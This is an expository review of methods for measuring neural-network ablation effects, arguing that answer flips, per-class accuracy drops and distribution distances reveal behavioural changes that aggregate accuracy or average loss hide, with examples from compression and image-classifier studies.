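# Measuring ablation effects through behavioral change rather than aggregate performance loss

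## What an ablation is and what can be measured after it

In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment that disables one part of a trained neural network and then runs the network again to see what changes. Researchers use it to work out what the part does. If an image classifier stops recognising dogs when researchers set a group of its internal numbers to zero, that group is probably involved in recognising dogs.

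After an ablation, researchers can measure changes in the network's test score, its output probabilities, the activations in its later layers, or the sentence or movement it finally produces. These do not always change together, so a part that looks indispensable by one measure can look unimportant by another.

### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is called the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. In networks that classify images, many units share one set of weights and detect the same small pattern at every position in the image. Such a group of units is called a channel.

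Language models have a more particular layout, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, which is just a long list of numbers. That vector travels up through the layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. Two kinds of part do the adding: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feedforward blocks, which work on one token at a time. At the top, a matrix $W_U$ converts the total into one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too:

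$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum \text{attention heads} + \sum \text{feedforward blocks}\Big)\,W_U$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the first layer. Most models also rescale the total just before the last step, which the formula omits. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The model picks the most probable token or samples one according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

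The third kind of network is the reinforcement learning agent, which learns by acting and collecting rewards. Its policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it observes, and in modern agents that rule is a neural network. One run of the task is called an episode, the sequence of states and actions in it is the trajectory, and the total reward is the return.

A component is any part of these networks that a researcher can ablate: a unit, a channel, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern across many units).

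### Replacing a component's output

Nobody can literally cut a component out of a network, because the layers above expect a number in that place. An ablation therefore puts in a replacement value that carries no information about the current input, and leaves every weight elsewhere alone. The common choices are:

- zero;
- the mean, which is the component's average output over many inputs;
- a resampled value, which is the component's output on some other input;
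- an optimised constant, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits to Li and Janson: the fixed value that leaves the ablated model with the lowest loss.

The choice can change the result. Of the four, zero is the most likely to put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Activation patching, like ablation, overwrites a component's activation, but the replacement is the component's activation on a deliberately chosen second input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Zeroing a component disturbs all the information it carries, which might include that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a place, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching in the component's activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the information about the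 landmark. Because the patched value carries information that points to a wrong answer, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the technique "counterfactual ablation", describes it as actively misleading the model. The terms are used loosely in the literature, and Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation" as another name for patching.

Ferrando and colleagues write the effect of any such intervention in one line. With $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$, $c$ for the component and $\tilde h$ for the replacement value,

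$$\text{effect of } c = \text{diff}\big(f(x),\; f(x \mid \text{do}(c=\tilde h))\big).$$

The "do" means that the experimenter sets $c$ to $\tilde h$, whatever the network would have computed. The formula does not define "diff". Ferrando and colleagues mention a few popular ways to define it, and a researcher has to pick one before learning anything about $c$ from the experiment.

### Another experiment with the same name

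Many machine-learning papers contain an "ablation study" of a different kind. The designers of a new system train it again without one of its parts, or with a simpler substitute, and report how much worse it performs. This is a good way to find out whether the part was worth including, but a poor way to find out what it does in the finished network, because a network trained without the part can learn to do the same job another way.

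Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* that retraining studies often serve to justify a design after the fact. They studied DETR, a network that finds objects in images. Its encoder processes the image, and its decoder proposes the objects. Based on experiments by DETR's designers, they expected the decoder's attention layers to be the most sensitive part. When they zeroed weights in the trained network, the encoder's attention layers proved more sensitive. The two kinds of experiment ranked the same parts differently, so results from one may not be a reliable substitute for results from the other.

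Pruning also removes pieces from a trained network, but its aim is to make the model smaller and faster, usually not to learn what the pieces did.

### From lesions to scores

The idea of ablation comes from the study of the brain. In the early nineteenth century, the French physician Pierre Flourens removed the cerebellum from animals, which then lost coordination and balance, as *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts. The best-known human case is the patient H.M., who had severe trouble forming new memories after surgeons removed part of his temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) describe how investigators infer a function from the dysfunction they see.

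Researchers in this tradition measured changes in behavior, and the effects they found depended on how closely they looked. Early in the twentieth century, Shepherd Ivory Franz combined brain lesions with tasks he had designed to test particular functions. According to *A little history goes a long way*, these tasks revealed effects of damage that plain observation had missed.

When ablation moved from biology to machines, the measured outcome shifted from behavior to performance. Hütten and colleagues trace the term, as applied to technical systems, to the AI researcher Newell, who proposed removing components and observing the effect on the system's performance. Neural network research mostly followed him. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) is a clear exception. It kept close to the biology, noting that for a brain "behavior is the output". Its network steered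 a robot that had to guide a metal loop along a curving wire without touching it. The researchers divided the neurons of the network's second-to-last layer into ten groups, zeroed the weights and biases of one group at a time, and recorded how the robot's chosen movement differed from the original network's choice on the same images. They did not use reward in the comparison. The result was a direction (without this group, the robot veers right), which is much more informative about a group of neurons than a lower score would have been.

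A year later, two of the same researchers measured accuracy instead. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) opens with the same comparison to brain research, then reports how ablating parts of two image classifiers affected accuracy, both overall and for each class. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) introduces ablation broadly, as silencing neurons and measuring the impact on the network's output. But the image-classifier experiments it describes all measure a fall in classification accuracy, either across all classes or for the most affected class. Researchers probably measure accuracy largely because it is convenient, since a classifier outputs only a label and the test set already contains the correct one.

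Neurologists often have no record of how a patient behaved before the injury, which *Structure–function relationships across scales* still lists among the limits of lesion evidence. Researchers who ablate a network still have the original model and can give both versions exactly the same input. This advantage is underused. Comparing accuracy figures makes little use of it, because each model's results are reduced to a single number before the comparison.

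### Between the ablation and the score

Ablating one attention head in a middle layer of a language model changes the input to the later layers. The head's direct effect is what it added straight to the logits, one term of the sum above. Its total effect is the change in the output after all the later components have responded to the ablation, and the two can differ a lot. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied neurons that oppose an earlier component even in the intact model. When the earlier component is ablated, their opposition shrinks too, so part of the loss never reaches the output. Later layers can also pass a disturbance on and add to it.

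The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. If the ablation raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. If it raises only one, the effect on that token's probability depends on where the probability started. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that raising a logit by two can increase the probability by one percentage point or by forty.

Ablations with similar effects on the logits can differ in whether they change the chosen token. Suppose the model gives "Rome" a logit 0.5 higher than "Italy" and always picks the top token. Ablating head A lowers the logit for "Rome" by 0.4, and ablating head B lowers it by 0.6. "Rome" had 62% of the two words' combined probability, which falls to 52.5% without A and 47.5% without B. The heads made similar contributions, but only ablating B changes the output from "Rome" to "Italy".

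The change can then grow, because each token the model writes depends on the ones before it. One different word may lead to a different paragraph, or the text may return to the same point a few words later. Similarly, an agent that steers slightly differently reaches a different place and acts on what it sees there, unless its next action happens to correct the error. The trajectories with and without the ablation may still earn the same return.

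The last step is to average the results over the whole test, so a question that the ablated model newly gets wrong cancels out one that it newly gets right.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) separates three of these stages: how far the output distribution moves, how many token choices change as a result, and how those changed choices lead to changed answers. A final accuracy figure combines all three. The paper studies compression, which means storing a model's weights with less precision or removing some of them. Compression has a different purpose from ablation, but it also disturbs a trained network, and compression researchers have thought harder than most about how to tell whether the network still behaves the same.

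### Performance measures and distance measures

Compression research also supplies the most useful way to sort the measures. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, separate "capability" metrics from "distance" metrics. A performance measure, their first kind, compares a model with the right answers. A distance measure compares the ablated model with the original model, whether or not either of them is right. Most points along the path from ablation to score allow both:

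| What the researcher records | Performance measure | Distance measure |
|---|---|---|
| Later activations | none | change in the activations themselves |
| Output distribution | loss; logit difference between a right and a wrong answer | KL divergence; total variation |
| Chosen answer or token | accuracy | answer flips; token flips |
| Text or trajectory | a grade; the return | departure from the original's text or trajectory |

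Loss is a penalty that rises as the right answer becomes less probable. KL divergence and total variation both measure how much two probability distributions differ. A token flip is a position in a text where the most probable next token changes. An answer flip is a test question whose answer changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Counting answer flips requires both an answer key and a comparison of two models, and it misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

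Answer flips show how the two kinds of measurement are related. Let $a$ be the share of questions that go from correct to incorrect after the ablation, and $b$ the share that go from incorrect to correct. Accuracy changes by $b-a$, while the flip rate is $a+b$. If 50 questions in 1,000 go each way, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the answers have flipped. However, accuracy can't change by more than the flip rate in either direction.

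Distance measures are not better in general, because they count every departure from the original model, including rewordings and changes in probabilities that have nothing to do with the task, and they don't measure whether the change was for the worse. This is fine for compression, where the goal is a faithful copy. But the goal of an ablation is to learn what a component is for, and a large distance alone shows only that the component was doing something.

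When an ablation leaves accuracy unchanged but shifts the output distribution a long way, these two measures alone don't determine the component's role. The component may do work that the test doesn't require. It may also matter to the test, but the gains and losses cancelled, or the changes were slightly too small to alter any answers. Or the replacement value may have pushed the network into an unusual state, so that the shift has little to do with the component's normal work.

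Even when different measures of an ablation's effect agree, they don't establish what operation the ablated component performs. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, disabled the transistors of a simulated games processor one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so it might seem reasonable to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that reading grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. Genon and colleagues similarly distinguish the behavior that a brain region supports from the operation it performs. An ablation measures a change in behavior, but the claims people want to make about components are usually about operations.

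## Task accuracy and average loss

Accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, can stay the same after an ablation even when many answers change, because newly correct answers offset newly incorrect ones.

Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions. An ablation makes 30 of those 600 answers wrong. It also changes 80 of the 400 wrong answers, 30 to the correct option and 50 to a different wrong option.

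| Original model | Correct after ablation | Same wrong answer | New wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 correct | 570 | none | 30 |
| 400 wrong | 30 | 320 | 50 |

Both models score 60%, but the ablated model gives a different answer to 110 questions (11%). The answer-flip rate is 6% (30 losses and 30 gains). Someone who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the component is irrelevant to this test.

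### Answer flips in compressed models

In the best-known study of answer flips, Dutta and colleagues examined whether a compressed language model could replace the original without users noticing. Most of their experiments used quantization rather than ablation. Quantization rounds a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, to fewer bits. They compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, in up to six ways and gave each version the same questions as its 16-bit original. They believed they were the first to identify flips caused by compression, though *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a compressed decision model, cites earlier evidence that compressed networks diverge from the originals on a narrow subset of examples while matching their accuracy.

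Accuracy mostly changed by 0 to 2 percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The 13.6% comes from the 7-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, but that model also lost 2.4 points of accuracy. Cohere's Command R+ is a clearer case because its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 69.522% both before and after 8-bit quantization. Even so, 12.4% of its answers flipped. However, a gentler 8-bit method, which left the activations at 16 bits, flipped at most 1.4% of the chat models' MMLU answers.

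Dutta and colleagues also tried three methods that remove parts of a model. Wanda sets a chosen fraction of individual weights to zero, SliceGPT deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, and layer dropping removes the last few layers. When they dropped layers from Llama 2 13B, accuracy on MMLU hardly changed at first, but flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed.

Of these interventions, only layer dropping is clearly an ablation. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so dropping a layer is the same as setting that output to zero, if the model isn't retrained afterwards. SliceGPT comes close because it removes directions from activation space, but it does so throughout the network at once. Wanda removes some weights but leaves every component in place, and quantization removes nothing, so both are only analogous to ablation. They show how a trained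 network reacts to a widespread disturbance, and the resulting flips can't be traced to a particular component.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) provides more direct evidence from attention layers. Removing up to eight of them lowered accuracy by less than 0.06 in most cases, across several models and datasets. The exception was Qwen3 4B on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews, where removing eight layers lowered accuracy by 0.13. With sixteen removed, accuracy was within 0.04 of the original. Removing eight more layers can hardly have repaired the model. Perhaps the first removals biased it towards one label and the later ones offset that bias, but accuracy alone can't show whether this happened.

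### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

It is surprising that gains roughly match losses, because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. A wrong answer that changes at random to one of the other three options also has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. A small disturbance can swap two options only if they were nearly tied, and near-ties are more common among wrong answers. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

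Let $p$ be the original accuracy, $c$ the share of right answers that change, $w$ the share of wrong answers that change, and $h$ the share of those changed wrong answers that become right. Accuracy stays the same when

$$p\,c = (1-p)\,w\,h.$$

In the worked example, the left side ($0.6 \times 0.05$) and the right side ($0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.375$) both equal 0.03. For the 4-bit Llama, the published figures imply that $h$ was about one half, well above a third. This is plausible, because when a model narrowly prefers a wrong answer, its second choice is often the right one. About 3.2% of the model's answers changed from right to wrong and 2.4% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

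The number of right answers lost need not equal the number gained, and the gap tends to grow with the size of the disturbance. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, counted both kinds of change for a 9-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list. Over 31,275 questions, the mildest compression lost 83 right answers and gained 82, while the harshest lost 769 and gained 472. Most of the changes were on near-ties. The original model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on only 16% of the questions, but these contained 86% of the answers that the harshest compression changed.

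*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) puts the margin account into a formula. If compression adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a margin $m$, the choice changes with probability

$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi(-|m|/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a margin of $2\sigma$ this is about 2%. (Felicio derives a related rule for token flips, which become more frequent in proportion to the noise when the noise is small.) The paper tests the idea on reward models, which score candidate replies so that the better one can be chosen. In each of 30 settings, at least 88.9% of the flips had margins below $2\sigma$. But the formula did badly for some chat models used as judges. For one it predicted 23.6% changed decisions, and the actual figure was 37.6%.

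Image models show a similar limit. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), the margin predicted which inputs would get a different label after compression, but only when compression had preserved accuracy.

Unlike random noise, an ablation that removes a component supplying a particular fact may push a whole group of answers in the same direction, including some with large margins. Flips in those large-margin answers are probably the most informative, since almost any disturbance can change a near-tie.

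### Average loss and perplexity

The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct next token, averaged over a text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to that average. Unlike accuracy, loss and perplexity respond to changes too small to alter an answer, and such changes are common. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), quantizing a model that answers questions about images changed only 265 of 9,000 yes-or-no answers but shifted the scores behind answers that stayed the same.

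But changes in the loss on individual tokens can also cancel out in the average. If the probability of one correct token falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while that of another rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the average loss is unchanged and perplexity stays at 2.83. Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for each token of a Wikipedia-based text under four kinds of quantization and found that the changes were roughly symmetric around zero.

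They then demonstrated the problem by adding random noise to a model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, but the share of tokens for which the model's first choice was correct fell from 61.3% without noise to 58.2% with the least noise and 21.5% with the most.

Cancellation in the loss is real, but probably less complete than this demonstration makes it look. Probabilities must add up to one, so the noisy values need rescaling, and rescaling raises the average loss. For noise of this kind, the expected rise equals the expected KL divergence between the clean and noisy distributions. Dutta and colleagues report a divergence of 0.20 at the lowest noise level, which should have raised perplexity to about 7.0. It stayed at 5.70, which suggests they computed it without rescaling. They also say it isn't clear whether such noise represents compression accurately.

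An average can also dilute an effect without any cancellation. If a component matters for one token in a thousand, and ablating it raises the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss rises by only 0.002, which is easy to dismiss.

### Later counts at unchanged accuracy

Several studies from 2026 have counted flips on a larger scale. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public test records. The median flip rate was 12%, while the median accuracy change was 2.2 points. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but some answers had flipped in 128 of those. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 17.17% of the compressed model's answers went from right to wrong and another 17.17% went from wrong to right. Singh points out that equal counts are more likely to arise by chance on such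 a short test, so this case shows only that such a result is possible.

On longer tests too, many answers can change while accuracy barely moves. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that 8.7% of answers flipped in an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, while its accuracy moved by 0.04 points. When Blagojevich and Sunderland's larger model was compressed to 4 bits, it lost 436 right answers, gained 430 and changed 134 wrong answers to other wrong ones. In *The Vulnerability Window*, 94 of a 4-bit judge model's decisions got worse and 96 got better.

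In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) count the questions that both models get right. If both score 60%, this overlap can be anything from 20% to 60%, and in the worked example it is 57%. These bounds are correct, but the paper's measurements are less trustworthy. Its main example is Vicuna 7B on Winogrande, a test with two options per question. The model scored 52% both before and after 6-bit quantization, with an overlap of only 29.4%. Two models that were each right 52% of the time, independently of each other, would overlap on 27%. If the reported overlap were right, the quantized model would have kept almost nothing of the original's pattern of answers.

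A difference in test set-up seems more likely, because on a science test their Llama 3.1 8B falls from 81% to 64% at 8 bits, the mildest compression, and then hardly changes down to 3 bits. They also convert an overlap of 68.2% into a flip rate of 31.8%, which wrongly counts the questions that both models miss. The flip rate calculated from their own accuracy figures is 15.4%.

### When accuracy is enough

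If a test closely matches the model's intended use, it may not matter which questions the model gets right, as long as it gets enough of them. Dutta and colleagues accept this. Kübler and colleagues go further and argue that flip rates are a poor guide to harm. Their 8-bit Llama with 8.7% flips was no less accurate than the original, while another version, which used 8 bits only for the attention computation and its stored values, had 9.0% flips and lost 0.79 points of accuracy.

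They recommend testing the direction of the flips. If compression did no harm, about half of all flips should be from right to wrong, and a clear excess is evidence of damage. This test seems right for someone deciding whether to deploy a compressed model on a familiar task.

Even then the flip rate is useful, because it determines how precisely a test measures a change in accuracy. If the models have the same true accuracy, the standard error of the change is $\sqrt{f/N}$, where $f$ is the flip rate and $N$ the number of questions. In the worked example that is 0.77 points. An unchanged score of 60% is therefore compatible with a true gain or loss of about 1.5 points.

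Dutta and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing that tests rarely match how people use models. Multiple-choice accuracy may depend on a single token, while users want whole paragraphs. They therefore used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with written answers, and had GPT-4 grade the answers out of ten. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 to 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits, although both versions were within one point of the original on MMLU. The researchers also read the answers and found some plain failures. For example, the 4-bit model did not begin a story with a given sentence when asked to.

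The grades are weaker evidence than they look. One compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.35 higher than the original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the grading, so a fall of 0.37 could be noise too. All six compressed versions of the 70-billion-parameter model scored below the original, which is harder to dismiss, but all six comparisons use the same baseline grade. Dutta and colleagues also call their own reading of the answers subjective.

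The objection is much weaker for ablation, whatever MT-Bench shows. Ablation is meant to find out what a component does, and which questions change is evidence of this. For example, ablating either of two attention heads might leave accuracy at 60%, but one ablation might change which geometry questions the model answers correctly, while the other changes which algebra questions it does.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, come closest to testing this. They zeroed one attention head at a time in four layers of four language models, and recorded which of 500 mathematics problems each ablated model solved. Accuracy often stayed level or rose, though ablating one head in the first layer brought it close to zero in three of the models. They then trained a system to choose which heads to ablate based on a problem's text. Given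 several attempts per problem, this generally solved more problems than choosing heads at random. The text shouldn't help if the flips were pure noise, so at least some flips are probably systematic.

The paper's claim that ablating heads improves reasoning is less convincing. For each subject, the paper compares the original model with the best of all the ablated models, and the best of many noisy scores would usually beat the original's score even if no ablation helped.

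### Churn between runs and trainings

Some answers change even when the model is unchanged. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. This can change which answer the model chooses when two score almost equally. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, 1.3% of its answers flipped. Changing the software, the number of processors or the type of processor flipped 2.4% to 2.8% of answers.

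Blagojevich and Sunderland found less of this noise, between 0 and 0.92% of 2,400 answers, and the amount depended on the set-up. One program reproduced the uncompressed models' answers exactly after a restart. With another program, the same 4-bit model changed 4 or 22 answers, depending on which two of three starts they compared. No published noise level applies to every set-up, so researchers have to measure their own.

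In an ablation experiment, the original and ablated models can easily run in the same program on the same batches of questions. If running the original twice gives no flips, the ablation very likely caused any flips between the original and ablated models. The scoring also has to stay fixed. Singh changed only the rule that extracts a final answer from a model's text, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% for the same text.

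Incidental details of an intervention can also change a model's decisions. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, image models that kept their accuracy after conversion to 8-bit still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions. Two 8-bit versions of the same model, which used different samples of 256 images to set the rounding, disagreed with each other about as often. An ablation that uses a mean or resampled replacement value also depends on a sample of inputs, so repeating it with a second sample would show how many of the changed decisions are due to the choice of sample.

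Training the same network twice can change its predictions more than its accuracy. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) defines churn as the share of data points on which two trained models disagree, whether or not either is right. Two models with similar accuracy make a similar number of mistakes, but not necessarily on the same data points.

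*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 60,000 training runs of one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Average accuracy was 94.41%. Whether a run classified one image correctly was almost independent of whether it classified another correctly. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points. Chance gains and losses across the 10,000 test images therefore mostly cancel, which is why accuracy varies so little between runs.

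The size of the effect can be worked out. Let $q_i$ be the share of trainings that classify image $i$ correctly. Two trainings differ in whether they get that image right with probability $2q_i(1-q_i)$. If errors are independent across $n$ images, the variance of accuracy is $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)/n^2$, so

$$\text{expected flip rate} = 2n \times \text{variance of accuracy}.$$

The paper's figures imply a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.15 points, and therefore a flip rate of about 4%. Two trainings of the same network typically score within a fraction of a point of each other, but on about 4% of images, one is right and the other is wrong.

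An ablation doesn't change the trained weights, so this kind of churn doesn't affect the comparison between the original and ablated models. It does affect studies that retrain a network without one of its parts, because about 4% of the answers on this task would flip even if the missing part had done nothing. Churn also limits how far a result generalises, since the questions that depend on a component in one trained network may not depend on its counterpart in another.

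## Accuracy on single classes in image models

Averages can also hide damage to a single class. An image classifier that sorts photographs into 365 classes can stop recognising one of them and lose less than 0.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. In 2018, two groups ran very similar ablations and drew opposite conclusions about which units are worth studying, mainly because one group measured only overall accuracy and the other also measured accuracy on each class.

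### Selective units and average loss

Many units in a trained classifier respond strongly to one class of image and weakly to the others. Researchers trying to understand a network often start with these units, because their job seems easy to name. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than the rest. They gave each unit a class selectivity score,

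$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. If a unit is three times as active on bedrooms as on other scenes, it scores 0.5.

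They then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the average loss on test images rose. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 (1 means the two orderings match, and 0 means they are unrelated). In a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

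Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, and that methods built on studying them may be misleading. The second suggestion follows if average loss is the right measure of importance. The first requires evidence that removing such units helps the network, which a low correlation between selectivity and importance doesn't provide. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports that removing selective units improved classification, but this was also an overall figure.

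### The same ablations, class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran single-unit ablations on AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They also measured each class separately. Let $d_k(u)$ be the number of percentage points by which accuracy on class $k$ falls when unit $u$ is ablated. With $K$ classes of equal size,

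$$\text{overall accuracy drop} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k(u), \qquad \text{maximum class accuracy drop} = \max_k\, d_k(u).$$

One unit in conv5, the last convolutional layer, responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Ablating another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, ablating that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

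Removing the bed unit barely changes overall accuracy, mainly because the two bedroom-like classes are such a small part of the test. The test had 200 images per class, or 73,000 in all, and those two classes lost 76 correct answers between them, or 0.1% of the test. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) attributes the gap between single-class and overall losses to gains in other classes, but the bed unit's result can be explained without such gains.

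The choice of measure also reversed the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of ablating it. In AlexNet, ablating more selective units caused smaller drops in overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues would have predicted, but larger maximum drops in the accuracy of a single class. Suppose that ablating unit A lowers accuracy on one class by 30 points and leaves the other 364 unchanged, while ablating unit B lowers accuracy on every class by half a point. The overall drop is 0.08 points for A and 0.5 for B, so B looks about six times as important as A by that measure, but A looks sixty times as important as B by maximum class drop. A selective unit is likely to resemble A, because its activation is low on most classes and removing it changes little there.

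Zhou and colleagues got both correlations from the same ablations, so the reversal can't be due to the two studies using different networks. They confirmed the earlier finding but showed that it was too narrow to support the conclusion about selective units.

Barrett and colleagues ask what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity doesn't. One candidate is the size of its weights. Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted both the overall and the maximum drop in accuracy when it was ablated. Meyes and colleagues similarly found that, in small digit classifiers, ablating the units whose incoming weights had changed most during training generally did the most damage.

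### How large a drop chance can produce

Taking the maximum drop over 365 classes is a problem because some class will always come out worst, and part of its drop will be luck. An ablation gives the same result every time on the same images, so the luck comes from which images are in the test set. If the test set contains several youth hostels that the network barely recognised, almost any disturbance will make that class look damaged.

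To estimate the size of this effect, suppose an ablation has no particular connection to any class, but makes 2% of answers newly wrong and 2% newly right. The flip rate is then 4%, so the standard error of the change in accuracy for a class of 200 images is $\sqrt{0.04/200}$, or 1.4 points. The largest of 365 such drops will typically be near 4 points. The figures below apply the same 2% to three common tests.

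| Test | Classes | Images per class | Most that losing one class can cost overall | Typical chance change in a class | Largest chance drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | about 1,000 | about 10 points | 0.6 points | about 1 point |
| Places | 365 | 200 | 0.27 points | 1.4 points | about 4 points |
| ImageNet (photographs of objects) | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1 points | 2.8 points | about 10 points |

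Class accuracy is therefore noisiest on ImageNet, where it is most needed. A 10-point drop in some class would be unremarkable on ImageNet but unlikely to occur by chance on Places. For the largest chance drop on Places to reach 10 points, about 12% of all answers would have to change from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right, which seems far too many for ablating one unit to cause.

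The bed unit was an illustration, presumably picked from many, so its effects should be compared with the largest drop expected by chance across every unit and every class. For the 256 units in AlexNet's conv5, that would be between 6 and 7 points. The falls of 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms are both well above that. A drop of 3 or 4 points in a unit's worst class would be very weak evidence of a real effect.

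Zhou and colleagues ran two further checks that bear on this, although they don't discuss chance in these terms. In the first, they randomly rotated the activation space and ablated the resulting directions, each of which mixes many units. Ablating these directions caused smaller maximum drops in class accuracy than ablating the real units. This is a good control because taking the maximum over 365 classes inflates both sets of figures.

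The second check used five copies of AlexNet, trained from different random starting points. A simple classifier was fitted to the units of three copies, then used to predict which class would be damaged most by ablating each unit in the other two. Given only a unit's selectivity for each class, the classifier was right 38% of the time. A uniform guess would be right 0.3% of the time, so the worst-hit class is probably not a matter of luck. The prediction still failed for most units. In some of those cases the classifier probably picked a similar class, but the class a unit is most selective for is an imperfect guide to what its ablation will damage.

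How much units specialise also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout on conv5, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step, the maximum class drops in that layer became much smaller. Dropout may lead the network to spread information across more units, because any one of them can be off at a given step.

### Ablating several units

Ablating units in groups gives larger effects. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed conv5 units one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units barely changed it. The comparison is a little unfair because they seem to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same validation images, so chance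 inflated the effect of the chosen units but not of the random ones.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking units on the training images and measuring the damage on held-out images. They used VGG-16, a larger classifier also trained on Places, and measured how accurately it told one class from all the others, where chance is 50%. Removing the four units most important for ski resorts, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, lowered accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 units lowered it to 53.5%. When they repeated this for every class, removing the top 20 units for each, accuracy averaged 53.0%.

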